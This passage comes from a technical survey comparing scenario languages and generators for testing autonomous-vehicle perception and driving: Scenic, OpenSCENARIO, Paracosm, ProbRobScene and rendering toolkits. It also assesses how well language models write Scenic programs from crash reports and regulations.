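Engineers can also search recordings with a program written only for that purpose. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduced 10,000 plain-English descriptions for 1,000 recorded drives. In its best approach, a language model receives a list of basic functions, such as "turning" and "accelerating", and writes a program that combines them. The program runs on the tracks of objects that a perception system has detected. Asking existing vision language models to find the scenes directly worked poorly.

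Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, improved on this with newer models. Their system runs each program on real drives, summarises what the program retrieves, and has the language model correct the code. Detected tracks contain gaps and sometimes switch from one car to another, so the system also repairs tracks and averages evidence over several frames. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 77% in deciding which moments contained a described scene, the highest in the competition. Guessing would give 50%.

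These systems need no human labels and accept descriptions of things that tracks do not include, such as traffic lights. But an engineer who starts from a simulated failure must describe it in English, and near-synonyms such as "passing" and "overtaking" may retrieve different drives. With a Scenic query, the same program generates the simulated scenes and finds matching real ones.

### What the retrieved data can settle

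If the detector also fails on the matching real images, the failure is not just an artefact of rendering. Success is harder to interpret. If the detector correctly handles all seven images of vehicles crossing a junction, its failure rate on such images could still be as high as 35%, by the formula for zero failures. The images may also lack whatever caused the simulated failure. For example, SqueezeDet's false boxes around a single car depended partly on the car's model, which the nuScenes labels do not record. Both papers by Kim and colleagues tested how well the search works, but neither checked whether a detector's simulated failures recurred in the retrieved data.

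A recording also cannot respond to the system under test. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the recorded car still brakes, because its original driver did. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that evidence about a whole driving system must include how its actions affect its later sensor inputs. Retrieved recordings can therefore confirm a perception error, but confirming the crash that followed in simulation requires a track test or another interactive test.

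The query for a car cutting in from the right matched none of the 700 Boston images, though drivers cut in this way every day. An empty result means that the dataset lacks the situation, that its labels are wrong, or that the program is too narrow. It is not evidence that the situation is rare on the road or that the detector would handle it. If the labels and the program are correct, the engineer knows to record that situation next or stage it on a track.

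## How other scenario languages and scene generators compare

Babikian and colleagues follow a common classification of scenarios into three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario describes relations in everyday terms, such as "the two cars are close together". A *logical* scenario expresses these relations as ranges of numbers, with or without probabilities, and a *concrete* scenario fixes every number. Most Scenic programs are logical scenarios with probabilities. Other languages tend to omit the probabilities, but some have features that Scenic lacks, such as measuring how much of the parameter space the tests have covered.

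### OpenSCENARIO XML

ASAM, the association developing OpenODD, publishes two standards called OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format for scripts, and ASAM (2026) released its current version, 1.4.0, in May. Each file contains a storyboard, which is divided into stories and acts. An act begins when a condition is met, such as the ego coming within 30 metres of a parked car. Events within the act then start actions, such as a lane change.

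ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* explains that a second file can list values for a script's parameters or assign them probability distributions. The format can therefore describe more than single concrete runs, but a reader has to open both files to see what varies.

Several simulators read OpenSCENARIO scripts. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists which features of version 1.0 its scenario runner accepts, and some are missing. TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support* does the same for a Japanese simulator. ASAM warns that the same script may give different results in different simulators.

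### Paracosm and coverage

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) presented a language in which everything in the world is a *reactive object*, which receives streams of values over time and produces others. For example, a car receives camera images and produces steering angles, and a pedestrian can watch the car's position and start walking when it comes close. Roads are objects too, so a test can change the number of lanes, whereas a Scenic driving program normally has to choose among the roads on an existing map.

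Test parameters look like this:

```
light = VarInterval(0.2, 1.0)
nlanes = VarEnum({2, 4, 6})
```

The lines resemble Scenic's `Range` and `Uniform`, but they define only which values are possible. A test generator chooses the values and tries to cover the possibilities well.

For parameters with a few possible values, the goal is *k-wise coverage*: for any *k* parameters, the tests must include every combination of their values. With *N* two-valued parameters, Majumdar and colleagues calculate that

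2<sup>*k*</sup> (*k* ln *N* − ln *δ*)

random tests achieve this with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Twenty such parameters have over a million combinations, but 43 tests cover every pair with 99% probability. They could still miss a failure that needs four conditions at once.

For continuous parameters, Paracosm measures *dispersion*, the size of the largest box in the parameter space that contains no test. In one experiment, a neural network drove a car towards a pedestrian who started crossing at 2 to 10 metres per second when the car was 30 to 60 metres away. The largest empty box covered 9.2% of this space after 100 random tests and 4.1% after 100 Halton samples. The smaller box was roughly 2 metres per second by 5 metres. Collisions occurred in 7% of the random tests and 10% of the Halton tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The network had trained only on pedestrians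 walking at 1 metre per second, so every test was outside its training conditions.

Another network had to follow a car through fog. In 51 tests with thinner fog, it collided 12 times and failed to move 5 metres once. In 49 tests with denser fog, it never collided, but it failed to move 5 metres in 15 of them. Checking only for collisions would have made the denser fog look safer.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested perception separately. They trained a network to mark the road in images of a two-lane street with five cars at noon. In those conditions, it found 70% of the road's pixels and wrongly marked 5.1% of the other pixels as road. In the evening, the figures were 53.4% and 22.4%. On an empty four-lane road at noon, it found 83.3% of the road's pixels but wrongly marked 21% of the others. Tests with good coverage of conditions reveal such differences, but calculating a failure rate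 also requires weighting the conditions.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL

In a *declarative* language, the user states what must be true of a run, and a tool works out how to produce one. Foretellix, the company with the constraint-based test generator, developed a declarative language called M-SDL. ASAM adopted its concepts in the second standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 in March and lists 26 organisations as its authors, including BMW, Bosch, Volvo, Siemens, Tencent and Foretellix, but this list doesn't show who uses the standard.

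A range in this language limits a value but doesn't define a probability distribution over it. In ASAM's *8.9 Movement modifiers*, `speed(speed: [30kph..70kph])` makes the tool pick one speed and hold it for the whole drive. Writing `speed_range` instead lets the tool vary the speed in any way within the limits. Neither form requires 35 km/h to be as likely as 65 km/h, as Scenic's `Range(30, 70)` does. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), version 2.2.0 has no built-in distributions, but a scenario can call an external function that supplies them.

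The standard defines a scenario by the runs it accepts. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, from version 2.0, says that it does not define how to choose the next step of a run. Two tools can therefore correctly produce quite different simulations from the same file.

Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, built what they believe is the first open-source tool to generate simulations from OpenSCENARIO DSL. It supports part of the language and works in four steps:

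1. It translates the text into a state machine whose transitions are conditions, such as "car 1 is in the lane to the left of car 2".
2. A logic solver divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, then searches for a sequence of moves that meets the conditions in order without a collision.
3. A motion planner drives the simulated cars through the resulting waypoints.
4. A monitor checks the recorded run against the state machine and rejects it if they do not match.

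Bartocci and colleagues generated ten runs for each of seven scenarios, and all 70 matched their scenarios. But the runs of each scenario were very similar, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. The runs varied more when the tool first randomly chose values such as the starting distances and then solved for the rest, though some of those runs failed the monitor's check or timed out.

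The tool also exposed a gap in one of the texts. In the overtaking scenario, car 1 starts behind car 2 in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, gets ahead, and ends in front of it in the same lane. In one run, car 1 moved left and stayed there, and car 2 then changed lanes to follow it. Every constraint held, yet car 1 had not really overtaken in the intended sense. Bartocci and colleagues' correction fixes car 2's lane at the start and the end, which, under the rules they give, still allows it to wander in between. (In the full standard, a `lane` constraint with no stated time applies throughout.)

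Scenic has been called "operational" because its programs spell out how a scenario unfolds. That description fits its behaviours better than its requirements. An engineer who writes overtaking as a behaviour has to write more, but is less likely to get a scenario that counts as overtaking even though the car stands still in the left lane while the other car moves over.

### One scenario in two languages

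Suppose an engineer wants a pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van. In Scenic, with a library that defines vans, the program could be:

```
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
van = new Van left of spot by 0.3
walker = new Pedestrian on road,
    beyond van by (Range(-2, 2), Range(3, 6)),
    with regionContainedIn road,
    with occluding False
require ego can see walker
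require not (ego can see walker.position)
```

The last two lines define "partly hidden" to mean that the ego can see some of the pedestrian but not the centre of the body. Without `occluding False`, the pedestrian's own body would block the ray to its centre, and the last requirement would always hold. `regionContainedIn road` overrides the driving library's default, which keeps pedestrians on pavements and crossings.

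The definition is crude because it excludes a pedestrian with only one arm hidden and cannot express "between 30% and 60% hidden". The engineer would have to check that range by counting pixels after rendering. Scenic also treats the van as a solid box unless the library supplies its real shape, although the rendered van may have windows. The program leaves the street, the weather and the vehicles' models to the library's defaults.

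Here is a version in OpenSCENARIO DSL, using actions from ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions*:

```
scenario hidden_pedestrian:
    ego: vehicle
    van: vehicle
    walker: person

    do parallel(duration: 5s):
        ego.drive() with:
            speed([20kph..50kph])
            position([20m..40m], behind: van, at: start)
        van.remain_stationary()
        walker.remain_stationary() with:
            position([3m..6m], ahead_of: van, at: start)
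            lateral([0m..2m], side: left,
                side_of: van, at: start)
```

This text describes the drive better because it gives the ego a speed and the scenario a duration. It does not keep the van near the kerb or the ego out of the van's lane, though further constraints could do both. Hiding the pedestrian is harder because the grammar in ASAM's *7.2 Language structure and syntax* has no counterpart to `can see`, so the engineer might call an external function that calculates lines of sight. As written, the text also accepts a pedestrian in full view to the left of the van.

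The larger difference is that the Scenic program, together with a map and a library, defines one probability distribution over scenes, while the other text defines a set of acceptable runs. A detector's recall on scenes sampled from the Scenic program therefore estimates its recall under that distribution. A tool could comply with the other text and still start the ego exactly 20 metres behind the van every time.

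Such a tool would do badly on coverage, however, which the DSL handles better. Its `cover` statement records chosen quantities, and ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* describes how to divide them into buckets. With 5-metre buckets for the starting distance, the engineer would see at once that three of the four were empty.

### ProbRobScene

Most of the difficulty in describing a tabletop scene is specifying where objects can go, and one object often has to satisfy several spatial relations at once. *ProbRobScene* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) adapts Scenic's syntax for scenes with robot arms. In Scenic, `left of tray by 0.1` gives a particular position, while in ProbRobScene `left of tray` means anywhere to the left of the tray. An object can have several such specifiers, and its position must satisfy all of them.

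Each specifier defines a convex region, which ProbRobScene stores as a list of flat boundaries. A tabletop 1.2 metres long, for example, contributes *x* ≤ 0.6 and −*x* ≤ 0.6. The whole list has the form

*A***x** ≤ **b**,

with one row for each boundary. To combine two regions, the software simply joins their lists. If the whole object must fit inside, it erodes the region, as Scenic's pruning does. For a cube 10 centimetres wide, each edge of the tabletop moves inwards by 5 centimetres if the cube stands parallel to it and by about 7 if the cube is turned by 45 degrees.

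ProbRobScene then draws a point by *hit-and-run sampling*. From a point inside the region, it picks a random direction, finds where a line in that direction leaves the region on each side, and moves to a random point between the two. After enough repetitions, the point is close to uniformly distributed over the region. Markov chain methods like this one could take very long to move between two separate streets in a driving scene, but a convex region has no such gaps. Requiring convexity means that an L-shaped worktop or a road network can't be a single region. The software also still has to reject scenes in which objects collide.

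Innes and Ramamoorthy tested ProbRobScene on a scene with two robot arms, two trays, a cube and a ceiling camera. Naive rejection sampling, which samples everything from the whole space and checks the relations afterwards, rejected 213 attempts for each valid scene. ProbRobScene rejected none in generating 100 scenes. The improvement is large, but the test does not compare ProbRobScene with Scenic, whose specifiers also place objects directly.

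In each of the 100 scenes, one arm had to pick up the cube and pass it to the other, which had to put it in the second tray. The arms succeeded 74 times. In 13 scenes the vision software failed to locate the cube, because an arm hid it or it lay partly outside the picture. In eight the arm could not find a path, and in five the cube sat too close to a corner of the tray for a good grip. The success rate on this distribution could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Moving the camera may fix the 13 vision failures without any retraining.

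### Toolkits that randomize and render

Many engineers who need training images write Python scripts for a rendering toolkit instead of using a scenario language. In NVIDIA's Omniverse Replicator, a script registers *randomizers*, functions that scatter objects or change materials and lights, and a trigger runs them before each frame. BlenderProc and Kubric both render with the 3D program Blender. Kubric adds a physics engine and can spread its work over thousands of machines. Infinigen generates plants, terrain and furniture from mathematical rules, so even the shapes and surfaces vary between scenes.

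These toolkits give much finer control over appearance than a Scenic program has over a driving game. They can vary the roughness of a metal surface or the size of a lamp, and they output segmentation masks and depth with each image. For a detector that has to find shiny parts in a bin, control over appearance may matter more than any relation between the parts.

Scene generators such as BlenderProc don't define the distribution separately from the code that produces it. BlenderProc's pose sampler, for example, places objects one at a time and retries only the one that collides. Suppose a cup and a bowl go on a shelf with four places in a row, with at least one empty place between them. There are six valid arrangements, and the cup is at an end of the shelf in four of them. Rejecting whole scenes, as Scenic does, puts the cup at an end 67% of the time. Placing the cup first and retrying only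 the bowl puts it there 50% of the time. Either result might suit the engineer, but the second depends on which object the script places first.

Infinigen's indoor version has a language for constraints, such as chairs facing a table. Its solver looks for a room that satisfies them as well as possible, so the search again determines how likely each room is.

| | Probabilities | Constraints | Geometry | Movement | Coverage goals | Appearance |
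|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | built in | `require` | 3D shapes, maps | behaviours | none built in | simulator's settings |
| Paracosm | ranges only | mostly as code | road pieces | reactive objects | k-wise, dispersion | game-engine models |
| OpenSCENARIO XML | separate file | mostly fixed values | road coordinates | triggers, actions | left to other tools | left to simulator |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | external functions | `keep`, modifiers | road coordinates | actions | `cover` | left to simulator |
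| ProbRobScene | built in | overlapping regions | convex 3D regions | none | none | object properties |
| Python toolkits | whatever the script does | mostly as code | 3D shapes | animation, physics | none built in | materials, lights, cameras |

### Learned generators

A neural network trained on driving video can now generate new video of streets that nobody has modelled. Rain and dirt often look more realistic in this video than in a game engine's. But a prompt such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the rain" doesn't specify positions, so it provides no exact bounding boxes to use as labels. It also doesn't set the probability of each van distance or colour. Those probabilities depend on the training videos and the network's biases, and an engineer can estimate them only by generating many clips and counting.

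Some generators accept visual inputs as well as text. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, for instance, generates video that follows depth maps, outlines or segmentation masks. A scenario program could therefore set the objects' positions, a simulator could render the masks, and the generator could supply the appearance. *SimWorld*, the study of open-cast mines, combined a simulator and a generative model in this way.

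The combination keeps the program's distribution over layouts, but its labels are correct only if the network follows the layout. Partly hidden pedestrians are hard because the network can easily paint over a few pixels of shoulder beside a van. If it does, the labels include a pedestrian the image doesn't show, the same error Scenic 2 made with cars behind buildings. An engineer can run a second detector on the images to find missing pedestrians, but that detector is most likely to fail on the same few pixels.

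## Scenario programs written by language models

A language model can turn the kind of text used to prompt a video generator into a scenario program, which must specify the objects' positions and their probabilities. Writing such a program by hand requires knowing the language, the simulator's library and the traffic situation. Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* that hand-written scenarios give precise control but are hard to produce in large numbers.

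Crash reports provide plenty of text to start from. California requires companies to report every autonomous vehicle crash, and Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) collected more than 500 of these reports for *ScenicNL*. They describe an earlier project that paid trained experts to reconstruct just 72 crashes.

Most systems that automate the work follow some version of this loop:

1. An engineer supplies a text, such as a crash report, a traffic regulation or an idea for a test.
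2. A language model writes a scenario program, usually with a few example programs in its prompt.
3. The compiler checks the program. If it finds an error, the model receives the message and tries again.
4. The language samples a scene and the simulator runs it. Errors at this stage can also go back to the model.

The main obstacle was that models had been trained on very little Scenic code. Elmaaroufi and colleagues counted fewer than 30 public examples, too few to train a model on. Unaided models often wrote Python-like code that called functions Scenic does not have.

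### Programs from crash reports

ScenicNL, built by Elmaaroufi and colleagues, has a language model reason about a crash report before writing code. The model first plays three crash-reconstruction experts who debate which objects in the report matter. It then writes questions about what the report leaves out, such as a vehicle's speed, and the "experts" answer each one with a value or a probability distribution. The model then writes the code one part at a time. For some parts, the system uses *constrained decoding*, which stops the model from producing text that breaks given rules. The compiler checks each part before the system joins them. In one case, the language model left out the quotation marks around a lorry's model name and added them after it received the error message.

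| Method | Programs that compile | Human score (out of 5) | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Request with examples | 11% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Constrained decoding alone | 26% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| ScenicNL | 90% | 4.3 | 110 |

The simpler methods received no compiler feedback, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of the staged prompts from that of repair. The human scores also come only from easy reports, in which one road user moves, for example when it hits a stationary car. Many of the other crashes happened in places that CARLA's maps lack, such as car parks, or involved manoeuvres, such as overtaking, that the model had trouble breaking into steps.

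Written crash reports can be vague about where the vehicles were, so *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) gives the language model the crash diagram as well as the text. It draws on a US federal database of more than 2,500 detailed reports.

### Assembling programs from snippets

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) builds Scenic programs from stored snippets instead of asking the model to write a whole program. The researchers split Scenic's example programs into snippets for three components: how the other road user behaves, what the road looks like, and where the objects start. GPT-4 wrote more snippets, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. The model divides a new description into the same three components, and the system retrieves the snippet whose description is closest in meaning to each. This makes errors in the code less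 likely, but the system can only describe what its snippets cover.

Zhang and colleagues used ChatScene to look for collisions in eight kinds of traffic situation. For each description and route, they ran 50 simulations and kept the two most difficult. Three trained driving agents crashed in 83.1% of the selected scenes on average, compared with 67.6% for the best competing method. After further training on ChatScene's scenes, one agent's collision rate on routes held back for testing fell from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after training on the best competitor's scenes.

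These drivers received the distance to the next waypoint, two measures of their own motion and a signal for vehicles in front. They had no camera, so the results concern driving decisions rather than perception. The same kind of script can also be used in a perception test. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) uses language models to write Scenic programs for collisions as the first step in generating realistic video.

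### Large and small models

In *David vs. Goliath* (October 2025), Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues compared how well 13 models write Scenic programs for CARLA. Their dataset pairs 146 programs with English descriptions. They adapted 77 of the programs from Scenic's library and 40 from ChatScene, and made the other 29 by filling in a template. They used 30 of the pairs, ten at each of three difficulty levels, as the test set.

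The simplest automatic measure of a generated program is its similarity to the reference program. If *e* is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, *edit similarity* is

1 − *e* / (length of the longer program).

Bauerfeind and colleagues also measured how many programs compiled and how many produced a simulation. Eleven researchers with automotive experience then rated the output of five models.

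GPT-4o came first with 52.8 points out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. Assuming failed programs scored zero, GPT-4o's working scenes averaged about 79 points and the smaller model's about 61, but the smaller model partly made up for this by producing more simulations, 23 against 20.

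The choice of examples in the prompt mattered more than the choice between these two models. None of GPT-4o's programs compiled when the prompt contained only a description. With three fixed examples, 37% compiled, and 67% compiled with the three examples closest to the description. Adding reasoning steps and documentation to those closest examples raised the rate to 87%.

Bauerfeind and colleagues favour small models because a company can train them further, run them on its own computers and keep its data private. They also mention the lower cost, but GPT-4o with its best prompt cost about two cents per program, so few engineers would choose a model based on price.

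Newer models have since surpassed all of those tested, and *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for small ones. The study used 123 descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, US crash data and a CARLA driving competition. Its system generates the road layout first, then the ego vehicle, the other objects and the conditions for starting and stopping. At each step, the model receives the code it has already written, so the parts are more likely to fit together. A program counts as successful only if it runs in the simulator, and people then score how well the scene matches the description.

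| System | Model | Programs that ran | Match among those that ran | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |
| Chat2Scenic | Gemini 3 Pro | 60.2% | 73.5% | 44.2% |
| ChatScene | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues' method | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |
| Chat2Scenic | five open models, 20–30 billion parameters | 0–1.6% | too few to judge | under 1% |

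The overall figure is the product of the two before it. Gao and colleagues designed both the system and the benchmark, which may favour their method, but the gap is large. Their system does not yet send simulator errors back to the model, and doing so would probably raise the success rate.

The near-zero scores of the open models are harder to interpret. In Bauerfeind and colleagues' test, a model with only half a billion parameters wrote programs that compiled 17% of the time, yet a coding model sixty times as large scored zero in Gao and colleagues' test. The regulations are harder to translate than most of the earlier descriptions, but the long, many-part prompts may also have contributed to the low scores. Gao and colleagues did not test the open models with the simpler prompts that had worked for small models.

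### Constraints that a computer can check

A language model can also write constraints and leave the positions to a solver. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *3D Software Synthesis Driven by Constraint-Expressive Intermediate Representation*, do this for furnished rooms and other virtual environments. Their system, Scenethesis, translates a request into an intermediate language, finds or generates a 3D model for each object, solves for the positions, and exports the result to the Unity game engine. Every spatial relation becomes one assertion. For "the lamp hangs above the table", it is:

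```
assert lamp.pos.y > table.pos.y + table.scale.y
```

Here *y* is height. Once the solver has placed the objects, software can test each assertion and list those that fail. An engineer can then change one line without regenerating the whole room. Scenethesis also includes conditions that people rarely mention, such as that objects must not overlap or float.

On 50 detailed requests, Scenethesis captured more than 80% of the users' requirements and satisfied more than 90% of the hard constraints, while handling over 100 constraints at once. The first figure measures how well the language model turned requests into constraints, and the second measures how well the solver satisfied them. The solver can satisfy only the constraints the model wrote, which may not fully express the request. For example, the assertion about the lamp requires only that it be higher than the table, so a lamp in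 the far corner of the room can pass the check without being over the table.

Rong and colleagues divide the work in the same way for traffic scenarios. GPT-5 turns a description into constraints on each vehicle's position and speed along its path, and the SMT solver Z3 finds values that satisfy them. The system solves the constraints again as the ego vehicle moves, so another car can still brake at the right moment if the ego vehicle is slower than expected. On 80 descriptions, the system produced the intended scenario more often than a learned generator. As with other solver-based methods, the constraints do not determine how likely each valid scene is.

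### What makes a generated program correct

A generated program can meet one of three criteria without meeting the others: it runs without errors, it produces scenes that match the text, and it defines the distribution the engineer intended.

Whether a program runs is the easiest property to measure, but it shows the least about the program's quality. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a Scenic file containing only comments compiles. They also describe a small model trained specifically for the task whose programs compiled 99.9% of the time but produced a valid simulation only 58.7% of the time.

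Researchers mostly rely on people to judge whether scenes match the text. Gao and colleagues had experts score the road, objects, weather and other aspects separately. Gemini 3 Flash got 90.7% for roads but only 58.2% for objects and their movements, which usually make up the event under test. Automatic measures are a poor substitute, as even the best text measure had a correlation of only 0.34 with the experts' ratings of single programs. One reason is that a small edit can completely change a scene. Replacing `Range(0, 10)` with `Range(0, 100)` in a 1,000-character program lowers edit similarity by only a tenth of a percentage point.

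None of these studies of Scenic generation measures whether a program's distribution over scenes is right. This is hard partly because the source text rarely specifies a distribution. A crash report describes a single event, and "a car brakes suddenly" doesn't specify how hard. A person who watches one simulation also sees only one sample from the program. If a tenth of a program's scenes are wrong, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten sampled scenes will show the fault. ScenicNL's human scores include one for *expressiveness*, which rewards programs for using Scenic's probabilistic features, whether or not the numbers make sense.

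One of ScenicNL's own examples shows what can go wrong. The report describes a bicycle hitting a stationary autonomous car. The language model listed the cyclist's behaviour before the crash among the missing details, then wrote:

```
BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)
BIKE_BRAKING_THRESHOLD = TruncatedNormal(5, 1, 4, 6)
```

Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so 95% of these cyclists ride at roughly 29 to 43 km/h. Only about one in 20,000 is slower than 22 km/h, although many city cyclists ride more slowly than that. A speed of 10 would be ordinary in miles per hour, so the model may have confused the units.

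The language model's guess at the cyclist's speed also affects what an engineer can learn from the program. Elmaaroufi and colleagues want to ask "what if" questions about how a crash could have been avoided. Suppose the cyclist starts braking when the car is 4 to 6 metres away and slows by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from 10 metres per second takes 10 metres, so nearly every scene ends in a crash. Stopping from 5 metres per second takes 2.5 metres, so no scene does. Whether the cyclist can stop in time therefore depends on a speed that the language model made up.

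ChatScene has similar ranges. For a car that "suddenly brakes", its published example draws the braking force from `Range(0, 1)`, so the car uses less than half of its braking power in half of the scenes. The system then narrows each range to within one standard deviation of the values that led to collisions. This helps it find crashes, but it does not make the resulting program a model of how people brake.

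### Reading the program

Supporters of generated programs can answer that an engineer can at least find such mistakes. A colleague who knows about cycling can spot the line `BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)` and change it, whereas a generated video has no such line to edit. Elmaaroufi and colleagues chose Scenic partly because its programs are short enough for people to read and edit.

But people may read a program and still miss its errors. Zhang and colleagues checked ChatScene's generated snippets by hand, mainly to see whether they would compile and work together. When Bauerfeind and colleagues prepared the published programs for their dataset, they found that the code often did not match its descriptions. This supports both sides, since careful readers found the errors, but only after publication.

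Reviewers are less likely to read programs carefully when there are many of them. Chang and colleagues generated programs from crash summaries in about 30 seconds each, and most needed only minor corrections. At that speed, a model could process 500 summaries in just over four hours, but a reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each program would need 125 hours.

Missing conditions are harder to spot than wrong numbers because no line of the program contains them. When a description does not clearly state the weather or time, Chat2Scenic uses clear weather at noon. A regulation that doesn't specify lighting therefore becomes a program that sets every scene at noon. The program runs and its scenes match the text, but a detector that fails at dusk would pass the test.

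Some of this checking could be automatic. ScenicNL already prompts the model to identify details missing from the report, so the model could also mark every number it guessed. The reviewer could then start with the cyclist's speed instead of reading all forty lines with equal care. Counting the sampled scenes under each condition in the operational design domain would also reveal the noon default, even to someone who hadn't read the program.
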